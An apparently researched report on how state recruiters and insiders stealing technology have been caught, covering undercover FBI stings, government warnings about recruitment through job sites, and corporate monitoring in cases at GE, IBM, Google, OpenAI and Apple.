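The FBI wrote that the Tesla employee acted out of patriotism towards the United States and a sense of obligation to his employer. He had neither asked for nor been offered any reward, including help with immigration or citizenship. He was also a Russian immigrant who had never reported to the FBI before, so a recruiter might have thought him a promising choice. The FBI was describing its own source in a document meant to show that he was credible, but his quick report fits the description.

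It also mattered that he could see what was happening to him. State recruiters try not to make their intentions so clear. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* describes approaches that start with a request for an article on a harmless topic and move slowly to sensitive questions. By the time targets realise that something is wrong, they have often shared information they otherwise would not have.

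Small payments make reporting harder. Five Eyes recruits receive from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, about what honest freelance work pays. An engineer who has accepted two such fees and never declared them can't report the recruiter without also reporting himself. Kriuchkov's hospitality did not create this problem, since the employee could tell his security office about a trip to Lake Tahoe without embarrassment.

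Fear for a job, a visa or relatives abroad may also keep people quiet. An employee whose right to stay in the country depends on his job has more to lose if his employer reacts badly. If his parents live in the recruiter's country, he may worry about them even if no one has threatened them. Kriuchkov did not threaten anyone's family, so the Tesla case can't be used to judge how people behave under that kind of pressure.

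Reporting a colleague carries a different risk, because the colleague may be innocent. Suppose one of the 1,200 people with access to Apple's building is a thief and a colleague reports him, but staff also report 1% of the others for something harmless. The security office then has reports on 13 people, 12 of them innocent, and can quietly check them all against door records and file logs. In a firm of 50,000 with one thief, staff reporting at the same rate would name about 500 innocent people.

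The quality of the reports therefore depends on what staff look for. Birthplace is a poor warning sign. In 22 of Collins and colleagues' 29 cases, the insider meant to benefit an organisation or government in the country of his birth, but nearly all foreign-born employees steal nothing. Reports based on birthplace would be mostly wrong and would probably make people like the Tesla employee trust the firm less. An interest in material outside one's own job is a better sign. The insider took such material in 18 of the 23 cases for which this is known.

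Collins and colleagues recommend that staff be able to report suspicious behaviour anonymously. This suits a worried colleague, because the company can check the suspect's files without knowing who reported the behaviour. But it works badly for an employee who has been approached, because investigators need that person to show them the messages and perhaps attend the next meeting.

Their advice to have staff report outside offers and consulting work is more useful for getting approaches reported. Telling a central office about a lecture invitation then becomes routine and accuses nobody. But someone who has kept quiet about his first fee has now also broken a rule. A company could reduce this problem by promising not to fire anyone solely for declaring late.

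### What governments tell employees

Western security services have warned about recruitment through networking sites for some years. New Zealand's service issued a public warning in 2024. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament that Chinese spies were trying to reach lawmakers through LinkedIn. The joint bulletin of 3 June 2026 was the first of its kind from the Five Eyes allies, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely fabricated".

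The agencies say recruiters used to write to their targets but now increasingly advertise jobs and wait for applications. They post on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information and interview them by video. The successful applicant writes a trial report, perhaps on trade or defence in the Indo-Pacific. The recruiter then tells him that the client needs more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging service. He may be paid from the account of somebody he has never met.

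This change probably makes reports less likely. An unexpected message from a stranger can arouse suspicion, but a person who answers an advertisement has started the contact himself and expects questions about his experience. The most useful warning signs in the bulletin are those that appear later, such as an unnamed client, a request for "non-public" information or payment from a third party, because a reader can recognise them even if the advertisement looked genuine.

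The warning applies less clearly to engineers. The agencies' examples are advertisements for foreign-policy and defence analysts, and their listed targets include holders of security clearances, soldiers, academics and journalists. The bulletin covers commercial technology staff only through broad phrases such as links to "economic sectors". A chip designer could read all of it without realising that she might be a target, although the approach to the GE Aviation engineer also began on LinkedIn.

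The agencies ask targets to contact their organisation's security office, and the bulletin gives the FBI's telephone number and website. Contacting a security office suits staff at large firms, but a freelancer who found the work on Upwork may not have one to call. The bulletin lists prosecution among the possible consequences of unauthorised disclosure, but makes no promise to people who have already sent a report or two to a recruiter and want to stop. These people have the most to tell investigators, and the warning may lead them to keep quiet.

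It is not known whether such campaigns produce more reports. The five agencies write that they have identified people who took part in these schemes, and that prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn clearances followed. They do not say how they found these people or how many approaches were reported. A rise in reports after June 2026 would be weak evidence that the warnings worked, because the number of approaches may have risen too. The services could learn more by comparing New Zealand, which issued its public warning two years before the joint bulletin, with allies that had not yet run a similar campaign. If warnings work, reports should have risen more in New Zealand in 2024 than in those countries.

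## How did double agents and undercover stings catch recruiters and insiders?

After the Tesla employee reported Kriuchkov, the FBI had the employee keep negotiating with him until it had enough evidence for an arrest. In a sting like this, investigators let a crime go ahead under their control, through someone the suspect trusts. That person can be a double agent inside the company or an undercover officer with no connection to it.

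A sting starts with a lead that identifies a suspect. Investigators then need someone who can plausibly talk to him and offer something he wants, which its owner has checked or altered so that losing it does little harm. They record the contact as evidence of what he asked for. Finally, they arrange a meeting somewhere police can arrest him, which may be the hardest part if he lives abroad.

### The trip to Nanjing

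The case against the intelligence officer Yanjun Xu is the best-documented example. The GE Aviation engineer whom Xu was cultivating kept an invitation to speak in Nanjing from his employer instead of reporting it. The Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), identifies the engineer as David Zheng, who is a different man from Xiaoqing Zheng of GE Power. He told The New York Times (*The Daring Ruse That Exposed China's Campaign to Steal American Secrets*, 2023) that he knew GE would refuse permission if he asked. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer, and after the talk he accepted $3,500 in cash.

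The FBI then began investigating the trip, but it has not disclosed how it found out. The US Attorney, the FBI, the Justice Department and GE all declined to explain, according to *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*, a reconstruction by the local television station WCPO. The FBI also refused to tell The New York Times. In June 2026 the host of *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast SpyCast, said the FBI still would not discuss how Xu came to its attention. She added that US officials had found the engineer carrying thousands in cash on his way home. A border search could therefore have been the first lead, but she didn't say that it prompted the investigation, and officers may have searched him because somebody already suspected him.

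The engineer can be ruled out as the source of the first lead. GE is harder to exclude, since it also declined to comment. But his colleagues believed he was going to a family wedding, and when FBI agents interviewed him five months later, they had evidence that he had visited the university, which GE would have had trouble finding out alone. The sting did not find him. The first lead most likely came from the government, so the case belongs under government intelligence unless it emerges that the border search came first.

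GE helped the FBI reach him without warning anyone. On 1 November 2017, IT staff collected removable disks and then laptops from his whole group, calling it a security review. GE's security officers asked him about the trip, and he said he had spent it with friends and family. Two FBI agents then asked the same questions, gave him several chances to change his answers, and confronted him with what they knew. Meanwhile, other agents searched his home.

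By then he had lied to federal agents and taken export-controlled files to China, and he could have been charged for both. The case agent, Bradley Hull, told SpyCast that the interview lasted nearly eight hours. Hull offered him a way out if he helped the FBI pursue the people who had targeted him. He later signed a non-prosecution agreement that barred him from working in aviation again. GE put him on unpaid leave straight after the interview, so the sting could continue without him being at work.

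### What Xu received and what he asked for

The engineer first wrote to the university official who had invited him, offering to give another talk around Chinese New Year. Hull had chosen the date because the campus would be empty. As Hull had hoped, the official referred the engineer to Xu.

The FBI wrote a branching script in English and Mandarin so that the engineer could reply at night without an agent beside him. Hull's team received a digest every few hours and told the engineer which branch to follow next. He typed the messages himself and used his own judgement about phrasing, but he mostly kept to the script because straying too far could have damaged the prosecution, Hull said. When Xu tried to video-call him late one evening, the engineer let it ring and later wrote that he had been putting his child to bed.

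In January 2018 the engineer told Xu that he feared layoffs and was collecting as much information as he could. Xu asked for the specifications and design process of the casing around a jet engine's fan blades. The engineer sent him a GE document that the company had altered to look useful but contain nothing of real value. Xu replied with a list of "domestic requirements". He also asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and GE removed the sensitive entries before the engineer sent it. Xu then asked for the files themselves. The US Attorney told WCPO that GE's experts approved every document and message in advance.

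Each piece of bait drew a more specific request from Xu, which showed what he wanted. Agents still had to identify him, because he was using the name Qu Hui and his science-association cover. They obtained search warrants for his online accounts, including an iCloud account to which he had backed up his phone for years. It held his identity card, pay slips, a diary of meetings with sources and a personnel form from the ministry. The diary also showed that Xu disliked his own supervisor, so the FBI's script had the engineer complain about a difficult boss.

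The FBI never meant to send the engineer back to China, where nobody would have arrested Xu. It had him cancel the trip and offer to meet in Europe instead. France was unlikely to agree to an arrest, according to The New York Times, but Belgium agreed. Belgium's economic espionage law is also very similar to the American one, which makes it easier to persuade a judge to extradite.

Xu flew to Amsterdam but did not have his superiors' permission to go to Belgium. The GE engineer told him that the engineer's own boss had arranged an Easter lunch in Brussels for the whole team. FBI staff from the embassy held the lunch and posed as the team, in case Chinese officers were watching. Xu was furious but came. On 1 April a surveillance team lost him in the crowd. Police arrested him and a colleague when he came to check the café a few hours before the meeting.

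At trial, the defence argued that Xu had only been arranging an academic exchange. In November 2021 the jury convicted him on all four counts. Two were for attempting to take GE's technology, and attempt charges suit a sting because the defendant need not succeed. The judge sentenced him to 20 years, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the judgment in 2024. President Biden granted him clemency that November, and he went home in a prisoner exchange. His link to the state is proven because he was himself an officer of the ministry.

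### Buying the stolen technology

Undercover officers can also pose as customers, as they did with Jiaqiang Xu (no reported relation to Yanjun Xu). He worked for IBM in China on a clustered file system, software that lets many servers share files quickly, and had full access to its source code until he resigned in May 2014. According to The Star's *Ex-IBM employee from China pleads guilty to code theft charges* (2017), the first lead was a report the FBI received in 2014 that somebody in China claimed to have the code and was using it in business. The public accounts don't name the person who made the report.

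The FBI identified the former IBM developer as the suspect, and in November an undercover agent e-mailed him, posing as an investor who wanted to start a data-storage company. Another agent later joined as the investor's project manager. In March 2015 the developer sent them sample code, and an IBM employee confirmed that it included the company's proprietary material. In April, according to Westfair Online, a business news site, an agent recorded him claiming to have "all the code". That August the FBI set up a small computer network to his specifications, and he remotely installed a working copy of the software on it.

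The sting ended in December at a hotel in White Plains, New York. He showed the agents source code on his laptop, pointed out the part that identified its owner, and named customers he had already supplied with the software, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*. He pleaded guilty to all six counts, three of them economic espionage, and was sentenced to five years in prison.

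He admitted intending to benefit China's National Health and Family Planning Commission. Westfair Online reports that the government said his company sold the software to the commission, while his lawyers described a free trial. But in both accounts, the commission was a user of the software. Without evidence that it asked for IBM's code or knew he had stolen it, the state link is "not shown", despite the economic espionage convictions.

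Klaus Pflugbeil was even easier to approach because he advertised. He had run the Chinese office of a Canadian maker of battery-assembly equipment from 1997 to 2009, according to *Battery Technology Trade Secret Theft Runs Out of Juice* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The commentary identifies Tesla as the company that bought the maker in 2019. Pflugbeil and Yilong Shao, another former employee, sold competing equipment through a business in China, and Google showed their advertisements tens of thousands of times a week.

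In September 2023 undercover agents met Shao at a trade show in Las Vegas and said they wanted a battery assembly line for a factory on Long Island. Two months later Pflugbeil e-mailed them a 66-page proposal priced at over $15 million. At least half a dozen of its drawings contained the trade secret, according to the Justice Department's *Resident of China Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. Police arrested Pflugbeil in 2024 when he travelled to Long Island to meet the supposed buyers. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and Shao remained at large.

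The Justice Department did not explain in either of its announcements what first drew attention to the business. The advertisements are an obvious guess, but Tesla or a customer may have complained. Prosecutors charged a trade-secret conspiracy, not economic espionage. An official said that Pflugbeil's actions "stood to benefit" China, but nobody has alleged that a Chinese agency asked for the drawings.

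| Case | First lead | What the sting produced | State link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu, GE Aviation | The engineer's trip to Nanjing; the FBI has not said how it learned of it | Requests for GE's files, and a suspect in a country willing to arrest him | Proven |
| Jiaqiang Xu, IBM | A report to the FBI from an undisclosed source | Samples, a working copy, recorded admissions and a meeting in New York | Not shown |
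| Klaus Pflugbeil, battery equipment | Not public | A proposal containing the drawings, and a trip to New York | Not shown |

### What a sting can and can't find

In all three cases, the sting was most useful for showing intent. An engineer found with company files on his laptop can claim that he forgot about them or wanted to work at home. This defence is much weaker after he has offered the files to a stranger, explained where they came from and described how to hide their origin, as the former IBM developer did. A sting can also bring a suspect within reach of the police. The stings were less useful for identifying suspects, since the FBI had identified the developer before it wrote to him and used warrants to identify Yanjun Xu.

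The undercover purchases worked because the sellers wanted more customers. An insider recruited by a state already has a customer and good reason to distrust a second one. Investigators could hardly have caught the GE Aviation engineer by posing as investors at a trade show. They needed to win his recruiter's trust or get him to confess.

A company could send fake recruiters to staff it has no reason to suspect, much as firms send their staff fake phishing e-mails. This might show whether people report approaches, but it would be a poor way to find someone a state has already recruited, because that person could report the fake recruiter and look loyal. Honest employees would probably resent the tests, and might mistake a real approach for another one.

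An operation against a recruiter can lead to insiders whom nobody suspected. Investigators found more than 2,000 contacts on Xu's devices, and Hull said these included someone at the vast majority of Western aviation companies. Not all of the contacts were sources, but the material helped prosecutors in other cases, including that of Ji Chaoqun, whom Xu had handled and who had joined the US Army. An undercover agent then approached Ji, who offered to photograph aircraft carriers, according to the Justice Department. Investigators obtained the leads in Xu's files through search warrants, so a company that caught one of his sources would not have had them.

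### What a private firm lacks

Hull told SpyCast that companies have often responded to an FBI warning about an employee by asking for the name and firing the person. His objection is that they then never learn how much has left the company. He was promoting cooperation with his own agency, but the GE case supports him on this point. A company can look at its own computers, while the FBI can follow the material outside. To repeat the operation against Xu on its own, GE would have lacked most of what made it work:

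- Power to arrest. A company can end a meeting or call the police, but it can't hold a visitor.
- Search and surveillance warrants. Without them, GE would have known only "Qu Hui" of the science association.
- A promise of immunity. An employer can agree not to fire or sue someone, but only prosecutors can agree not to prosecute him. The engineer's cooperation depended on that promise.
- Extradition. Belgium handed Xu over to another government, and would not have done so for a company.
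- Clearance for decoy material. GE could alter its own documents. But sending technical data abroad can break export law, and a company acting alone would have to be sure that what it left in was harmless.

A company usually wants the theft to stop at once, but the FBI may want the recruiter to keep asking for information. GE could accept a five-month operation because the engineer was on leave and its experts controlled what he sent.

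### Recording and deception without the police

A company that copies these methods can break the law. US federal law generally allows a participant in a conversation to record it secretly, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states are stricter. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it (Penal Code section 632). Anyone recorded illegally there can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is greater.

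An engineer in San Francisco who gets a suspicious call from a "consultant" therefore shouldn't secretly record it just because the security office asks. California exempts its police and people working at their direction, and federal agents can rely on federal law, so the same recording may be lawful if investigators direct it. Another exception lets a participant gather evidence of certain crimes, including bribery. It's unclear whether this covers a recruiter who pays a private employee for files, and the employee would struggle to work that out during the call.

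Written messages are easier to collect than recordings, because a person who receives an e-mail or a LinkedIn message can save it and show it to their employer. Much of the engineer's contact with Xu was in writing, so a company that asked staff to save such messages would preserve much of the same kind of evidence.

Deception also has legal limits. In 2006 investigators working for Hewlett-Packard, looking for the source of boardroom leaks, obtained people's telephone records by impersonating them. California brought criminal charges, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case. Posing as a customer is less risky when the goods are openly for sale. Tesla could have asked Pflugbeil's business for a quotation, directly or through someone it hired, and compared the drawings with its own. It would have needed legal advice on what the buyer could say, and it could not have arrested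 anyone.

### Canary files and marked documents

A company's closest lawful substitute for a sting is a canary file, a planted file that no employee needs to open. It might have an attractive name and sit among real designs. If somebody opens or copies it, the company gets an alarm and can check what else that person has been doing. Nobody has to impersonate a recruiter or record a call. Unlike a sting, the file can also catch a person whom nobody suspected.

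A canary file works only if the insider comes across it. Canary files might have caught some of the insiders in Collins and colleagues' study who took material outside their own jobs, but those who stole what they worked on every day might never have come across one. The former IBM developer had legitimate access to the code he took. A thief who copies whole folders is more likely to trigger the alarm than one who picks out a few files he knows well.

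None of the prosecutions described so far began with a canary file, and there is no reliable figure for how many recruited insiders such files catch. A company could measure part of this by asking trusted staff to pose as thieves and counting how many set off the alarm. It would also need to count false alarms. Backup software, search tools and curious colleagues also open files, so an alarm justifies only a quiet check.

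After a theft, a company can trace a leaked document to its recipient if it gave each person a slightly different copy. Ordinary identifying marks can also help. The software that the former IBM developer installed for the FBI contained information identifying it as the company's property, but he told the agents that he could write scripts to hide its origin. Pflugbeil sent a parts supplier drawings identical to the originals except for the company name, the date and the drawing number, which was written backwards, according to the Justice Department's *Owners of China-Based Company Charged With Conspiracy to Send Trade Secrets*. Thieves remove the marks they can see, so useful marks must be hard to notice and survive editing.

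For the mark to help, the owner also has to get a copy back. In the IBM and battery cases, the thieves were selling what they had taken, and undercover agents obtained samples. A document that an insider gives to a foreign intelligence service may never appear on the market, and then the mark helps only if another government's spies find the copy.

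## What did companies find through their own monitoring?

Besides using canary files, companies record which files their staff open, copy and send, and which doors they go through. In some prosecuted cases, one of these records gave the first lead. In others, nobody looked at the records for months or years, until a resignation or a call from the FBI prompted a check.

### Four kinds of check

Data-loss alerts come from software on employees' computers or at the point where the company's network meets the internet. When a file leaves by e-mail, upload or thumb drive, the software checks the transfer against rules. Content rules cover files that are labeled "confidential" or match a known sensitive document. Destination rules cover transfers to places such as private e-mail accounts. Volume rules compare the amount with what the same person normally moves.

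Servers keep access logs, which record who opened which file, when, and from which device. A log usually raises no alarm by itself, but someone can go back to it later if the company has kept it. Some firms also use software to find unusual patterns in their logs, such as an engineer opening documents from a project he doesn't work on.

In a leaver review, security staff search a departing employee's recent activity. The resignation triggers the search, so staff don't need to suspect the employee first. Phillips 66 discovered Hongjin Tan's copying this way.

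Physical checks include door badges, cameras and searches of rooms for hidden devices. Cameras record far more footage than anyone can watch, so most of it is useful only after investigators have a date and place from another source.

| Check | What it records | What sets it off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loss alert | Files copied, e-mailed or uploaded | A sensitive label, a private destination, an unusual amount | A photograph of the screen |
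| Access log | Who opened a file, when and from which device | Usually nothing, until somebody searches it | What the reader did with the information |
| Leaver review | A leaver's recent activity | A resignation | Older thefts, and anyone who stays |
| Physical check | Badge use, movements past cameras, hidden objects | A search, a strange object, a report | Who was holding the badge; rooms without cameras |

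### Watching one engineer at GE

In Xiaoqing Zheng's case, the FBI tipped off GE first, and GE's own checks then confirmed the suspicion. The first check found encrypted files on his work computer. Monitoring software can't match the contents of encrypted files against its rules, but a store of them is noticeable if the employee has no obvious need for encryption. The files weren't proof of wrongdoing, because an engineer might encrypt a supplier's data as a precaution, and they did not show whether anything had left GE.

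So GE installed monitoring software on that one computer. Software of this kind can capture a file before the user encrypts it, which a check at the edge of the network can't do. Within weeks the software caught him e-mailing files to himself. It could only record new thefts, so GE and the FBI had to work out from other evidence what he had taken before June 2018.

GE could in principle have found the files without the FBI by searching all its work computers for encrypted files that its own software did not create. It would then have had to ask many innocent engineers to explain their encrypted files.

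It had also had a plainer warning in Zheng's thumb-drive copying of 2014, but an alert is worth little if nobody follows it up.

### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

At Google, the company's own alert came first, but about 18 months after the copying began. Linwei Ding was a software engineer with access to confidential information about the machines Google uses to train its AI models. The original indictment alleged that he uploaded Google files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That indictment covered more than 500 files, and a later one covered more than 1,000.

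Spread evenly over those 50 weeks, 1,000 files would be about 20 a week, or four per working day. He may well have copied them in batches, but a patient thief could take that many by moving only a few each day. If a volume rule raises an alert when an engineer moves three times his usual number of files, an engineer who usually moves 40 a day could take 50 extra every day without triggering it.

According to the indictment, Ding also put the contents into new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A rule that looked for the original files would not have matched the new ones. Using a personal account on his own employer's cloud service may have helped him too, because traffic to it could have looked more ordinary than uploads to a competitor's.

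According to the indictment, Google detected a later batch of files that Ding uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. A Google investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any company information he held outside work. He didn't mention his earlier uploads, which Google did not yet know about.

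The rule that the December upload broke is not public. The upload differed from the earlier ones in at least two ways, the account and the country he was in, and either could have mattered.

*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Attorney's Office's press release on the verdict, says that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement.

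On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared in Beijing the month before as chief executive of his own company. The Wire China, whose reporter attended the trial, reports that he pitched to investors at an investment firm's event for start-ups. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the year of uploads.

Camera footage showed that somebody else had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the person as an intern and reports the prosecutors' explanation that Ding wanted to appear to be working from his office. The badge system correctly recorded the card, and on the day the investigator questioned Ding, the door records put him in the building. To discover that an employee is elsewhere, a company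 has to compare door records with other data, such as the country his laptop connects from.

This case counts as company monitoring because the December alert led Google to look at Ding. But the alert revealed only his latest uploads, and Google found the rest after hearing about his company. Google could have searched his logs on 8 December, before speaking to him. Companies can't investigate every upload to a private account in depth, because most are harmless. But searching one person's logs costs far less than a theft and, unlike an interview, doesn't warn him. GE handled Zheng's case in a better order, searching before it interviewed him.

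The search also depended on old logs. If Google had kept them for only 12 months, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of uploads by the time it searched. An ordinary review of a departing employee might also have missed the uploads, because a review of the 90 days before Ding's resignation would have started in late September 2023, almost five months after the last upload in the original charges.

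### What Google's records proved in court

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but left the trade-secret convictions in place, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

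Google's records showed what Ding had copied and when, which was most of what the theft counts required. The economic espionage counts also required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the judge asked what he had in mind when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the prosecution's most direct evidence about the Chinese state came later. In late 2023, Ding applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The jury also heard that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The judge did not think a rational jury could find that Ding had the necessary knowledge or intent while he was copying the files.

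On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports restitution of more than $189,000 and a $25,000 fine. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

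Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. The executive branch can impose sanctions without the proof that the judge found missing, so the grade for the state link remains "not shown".

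### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the evidence against him.

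Unlike GE, which investigated someone it already suspected, OpenAI found a recording device and then looked for the person responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the company determined that the recorder had been installed on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* says staff found it during a security sweep, but it is unclear whether the sweep was routine. If a tip prompted it, the first lead came from that tip rather than from the company's monitoring.

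The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports, citing the complaint, that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there. OpenAI then put a camera inside. According to the FBI, the camera filmed him on 5 October entering the room and checking behind the television. The same day, staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

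Like the software on Zheng's computer, the added camera let a company that had found something suspicious keep quiet and wait to see what the person would do next. Telling staff about the recorder on 30 September would have protected later meetings just as well, but whoever had planted it would then have had no reason to go back for it.

OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and where it had come from, and had identified a specific employee. It referred the matter to the FBI and fired him. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in crediting them, and its statement did not separate what they contributed from what people and cameras did. The models may have saved time in studying an unfamiliar device. The evidence in the complaint that ties Alfozan to the room is mostly ordinary: footage, a bag and records of what he had typed.

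Some of those records came from an internal productivity tool. The complaint says he repeatedly asked it about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli news report on the court papers, dates these questions to between 17 August and 16 September and says one asked for the day's meetings in a particular room. The first question came six weeks before anyone found the recorder. Nobody is known to have noticed at the time, which is unsurprising because engineers ask where meetings are every day. A detection rule might look for repeated questions about the calendars of rooms that a person can't book.

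Prosecutors also cite a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Tom's Guide reports that someone used it between 24 and 30 September to ask how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder, and that some of the questions contained identifiers matching the device OpenAI found. No one has publicly confirmed which company ran the chatbot. An ordinary employer could not see such questions on a private account, and investigators would normally need a legal order to get them.

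### What the quick discovery left out

The two days between installation and discovery were far shorter than the 18 months at Google, but they cover only one device. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of them recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. A recorder installed on 28 September can't account for meetings earlier in the month, so if the prosecutors are right, somebody was recording for weeks before the sweep.

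They also allege that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, had AI software transcribe them and renamed the files to reflect their content. His phone allegedly held images of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential. None of this is known to have set off an alert at OpenAI, and much of it may have happened on personal devices, where the company could not have seen it. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer data. That statement does not rule out the alleged recordings of speech.

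At the November bail hearing, a prosecutor said that one of the engineer's devices held 540 recordings and that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The week before, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, engaged in espionage or acted as a foreign government's agent. Both statements can be accurate, because an engineer may have company secrets on a computer without having stolen them.

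The case for a link to the Saudi state rests on Alfozan's contacts. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that, in October, prosecutors said he had been in frequent touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that prosecutors also said he had queried an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, the state AI company. The Saudi consulate offered to cover his whole bail. He could have received a job offer and consular help whether or not he was spying, and he denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers also offered innocent explanations for other evidence, saying that the electronics at his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter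 box.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October, then allowed it on 24 November on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Prosecutors had objected that the defence presumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for more time. Alfozan faces up to five years in prison if convicted. No link to a state has been shown, and nobody has established what the recordings were for.

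### Leavers

Apple had already lost data to Xiaolang Zhang, another engineer on its driverless-car project, before it heard about Jizhong Chen's photographs. Zhang came back from parental leave in April 2018 and said he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China and meant to join a Chinese electric-car company. His supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in security, according to the FBI's complaint. Apple then reviewed his network activity, which had risen sharply in his last days at the company.

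RANE puts the download at more than 20 gigabytes, some of which ended up on his wife's computer. Logs and camera footage also showed that he had removed a server and circuit boards from a laboratory. He later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and received four months in prison. The logs had recorded the downloads as they happened, but nobody read them until he resigned and a manager became suspicious. The known beneficiary was a company, so the state link is classed as "not shown".

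Reviews of departing employees can lead to disputes over who may look at what. In a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking its secrets, the defendants say Apple relied on unauthorised monitoring of one man's personal messages after he had left. OpenAI in turn said in October 2026 that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its investigation had found no OpenAI confidential information. The dispute does not involve a state and has not been settled at trial. But it suggests that employers should get staff to separate work accounts from private ones before they resign, because searching a private account afterwards may lead to a court case.

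### Photographs instead of files

In February 2026 American prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google and the husband of one of them. The three allegedly sent files on processor security and cryptography to places including Iran. Google's systems detected one sister's activity in 2023, and the company cut off her access that August. Prosecutors say she signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside Google. She and her husband then allegedly began photographing screens instead of sending files, and took about two dozen pictures of his work computer the night before they flew to Iran. The charges concern trade secrets and obstruction, not economic espionage, so no state link has been shown.

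If the allegations are true, the alert worked and the thieves switched to a method that the software couldn't record. Like Ding, she had signed a statement that prosecutors say was false. A signed statement can help a company in court, but these two don't seem to have helped recover anything.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, also first detected its case through routine monitoring, and announced in August 2025 that it had found unauthorised activity involving its secrets. That month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees over the company's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. They alleged that one of the three, who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, got documents from former colleagues and photographed them to help his new employer win orders. The files did not have to leave TSMC's systems for this, but employees had to open them, which left a trace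 in the logs. Prosecutors brought some of the charges under Taiwan's national security law, which protects certain technologies regardless of who receives them. The alleged beneficiary was a Japanese company, and there is no sign that a foreign government was involved.

### Workers who were not who they claimed to be

North Korean remote workers are easier to detect through monitoring. KnowBe4 discovered its false hire when its security software detected malicious software loading on the laptop it had sent him, almost as soon as he received it. At Amazon, according to its security chief, keystrokes from a worker who was supposedly in the United States took more than a tenth of a second to arrive, which was too slow for someone typing in the country. It turned out that a person abroad was controlling a laptop in Arizona. Another warning sign is several new employees asking for their laptops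 to be sent to the same address, because North Korean workers rely on helpers who look after the machines.

All of these signs depend on a mismatch between the person the company hired and the person at the keyboard. A recruited insider is the person the company hired, and he works from the expected place on his own laptop, often on files he is supposed to use, so the alarms that detect an impostor will not go off.

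### Which alerts came first

| Case | What made someone look | What the company's checks added | State link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE Power | An FBI tip | Confirmation: encrypted files, then a recorded theft | Not shown |
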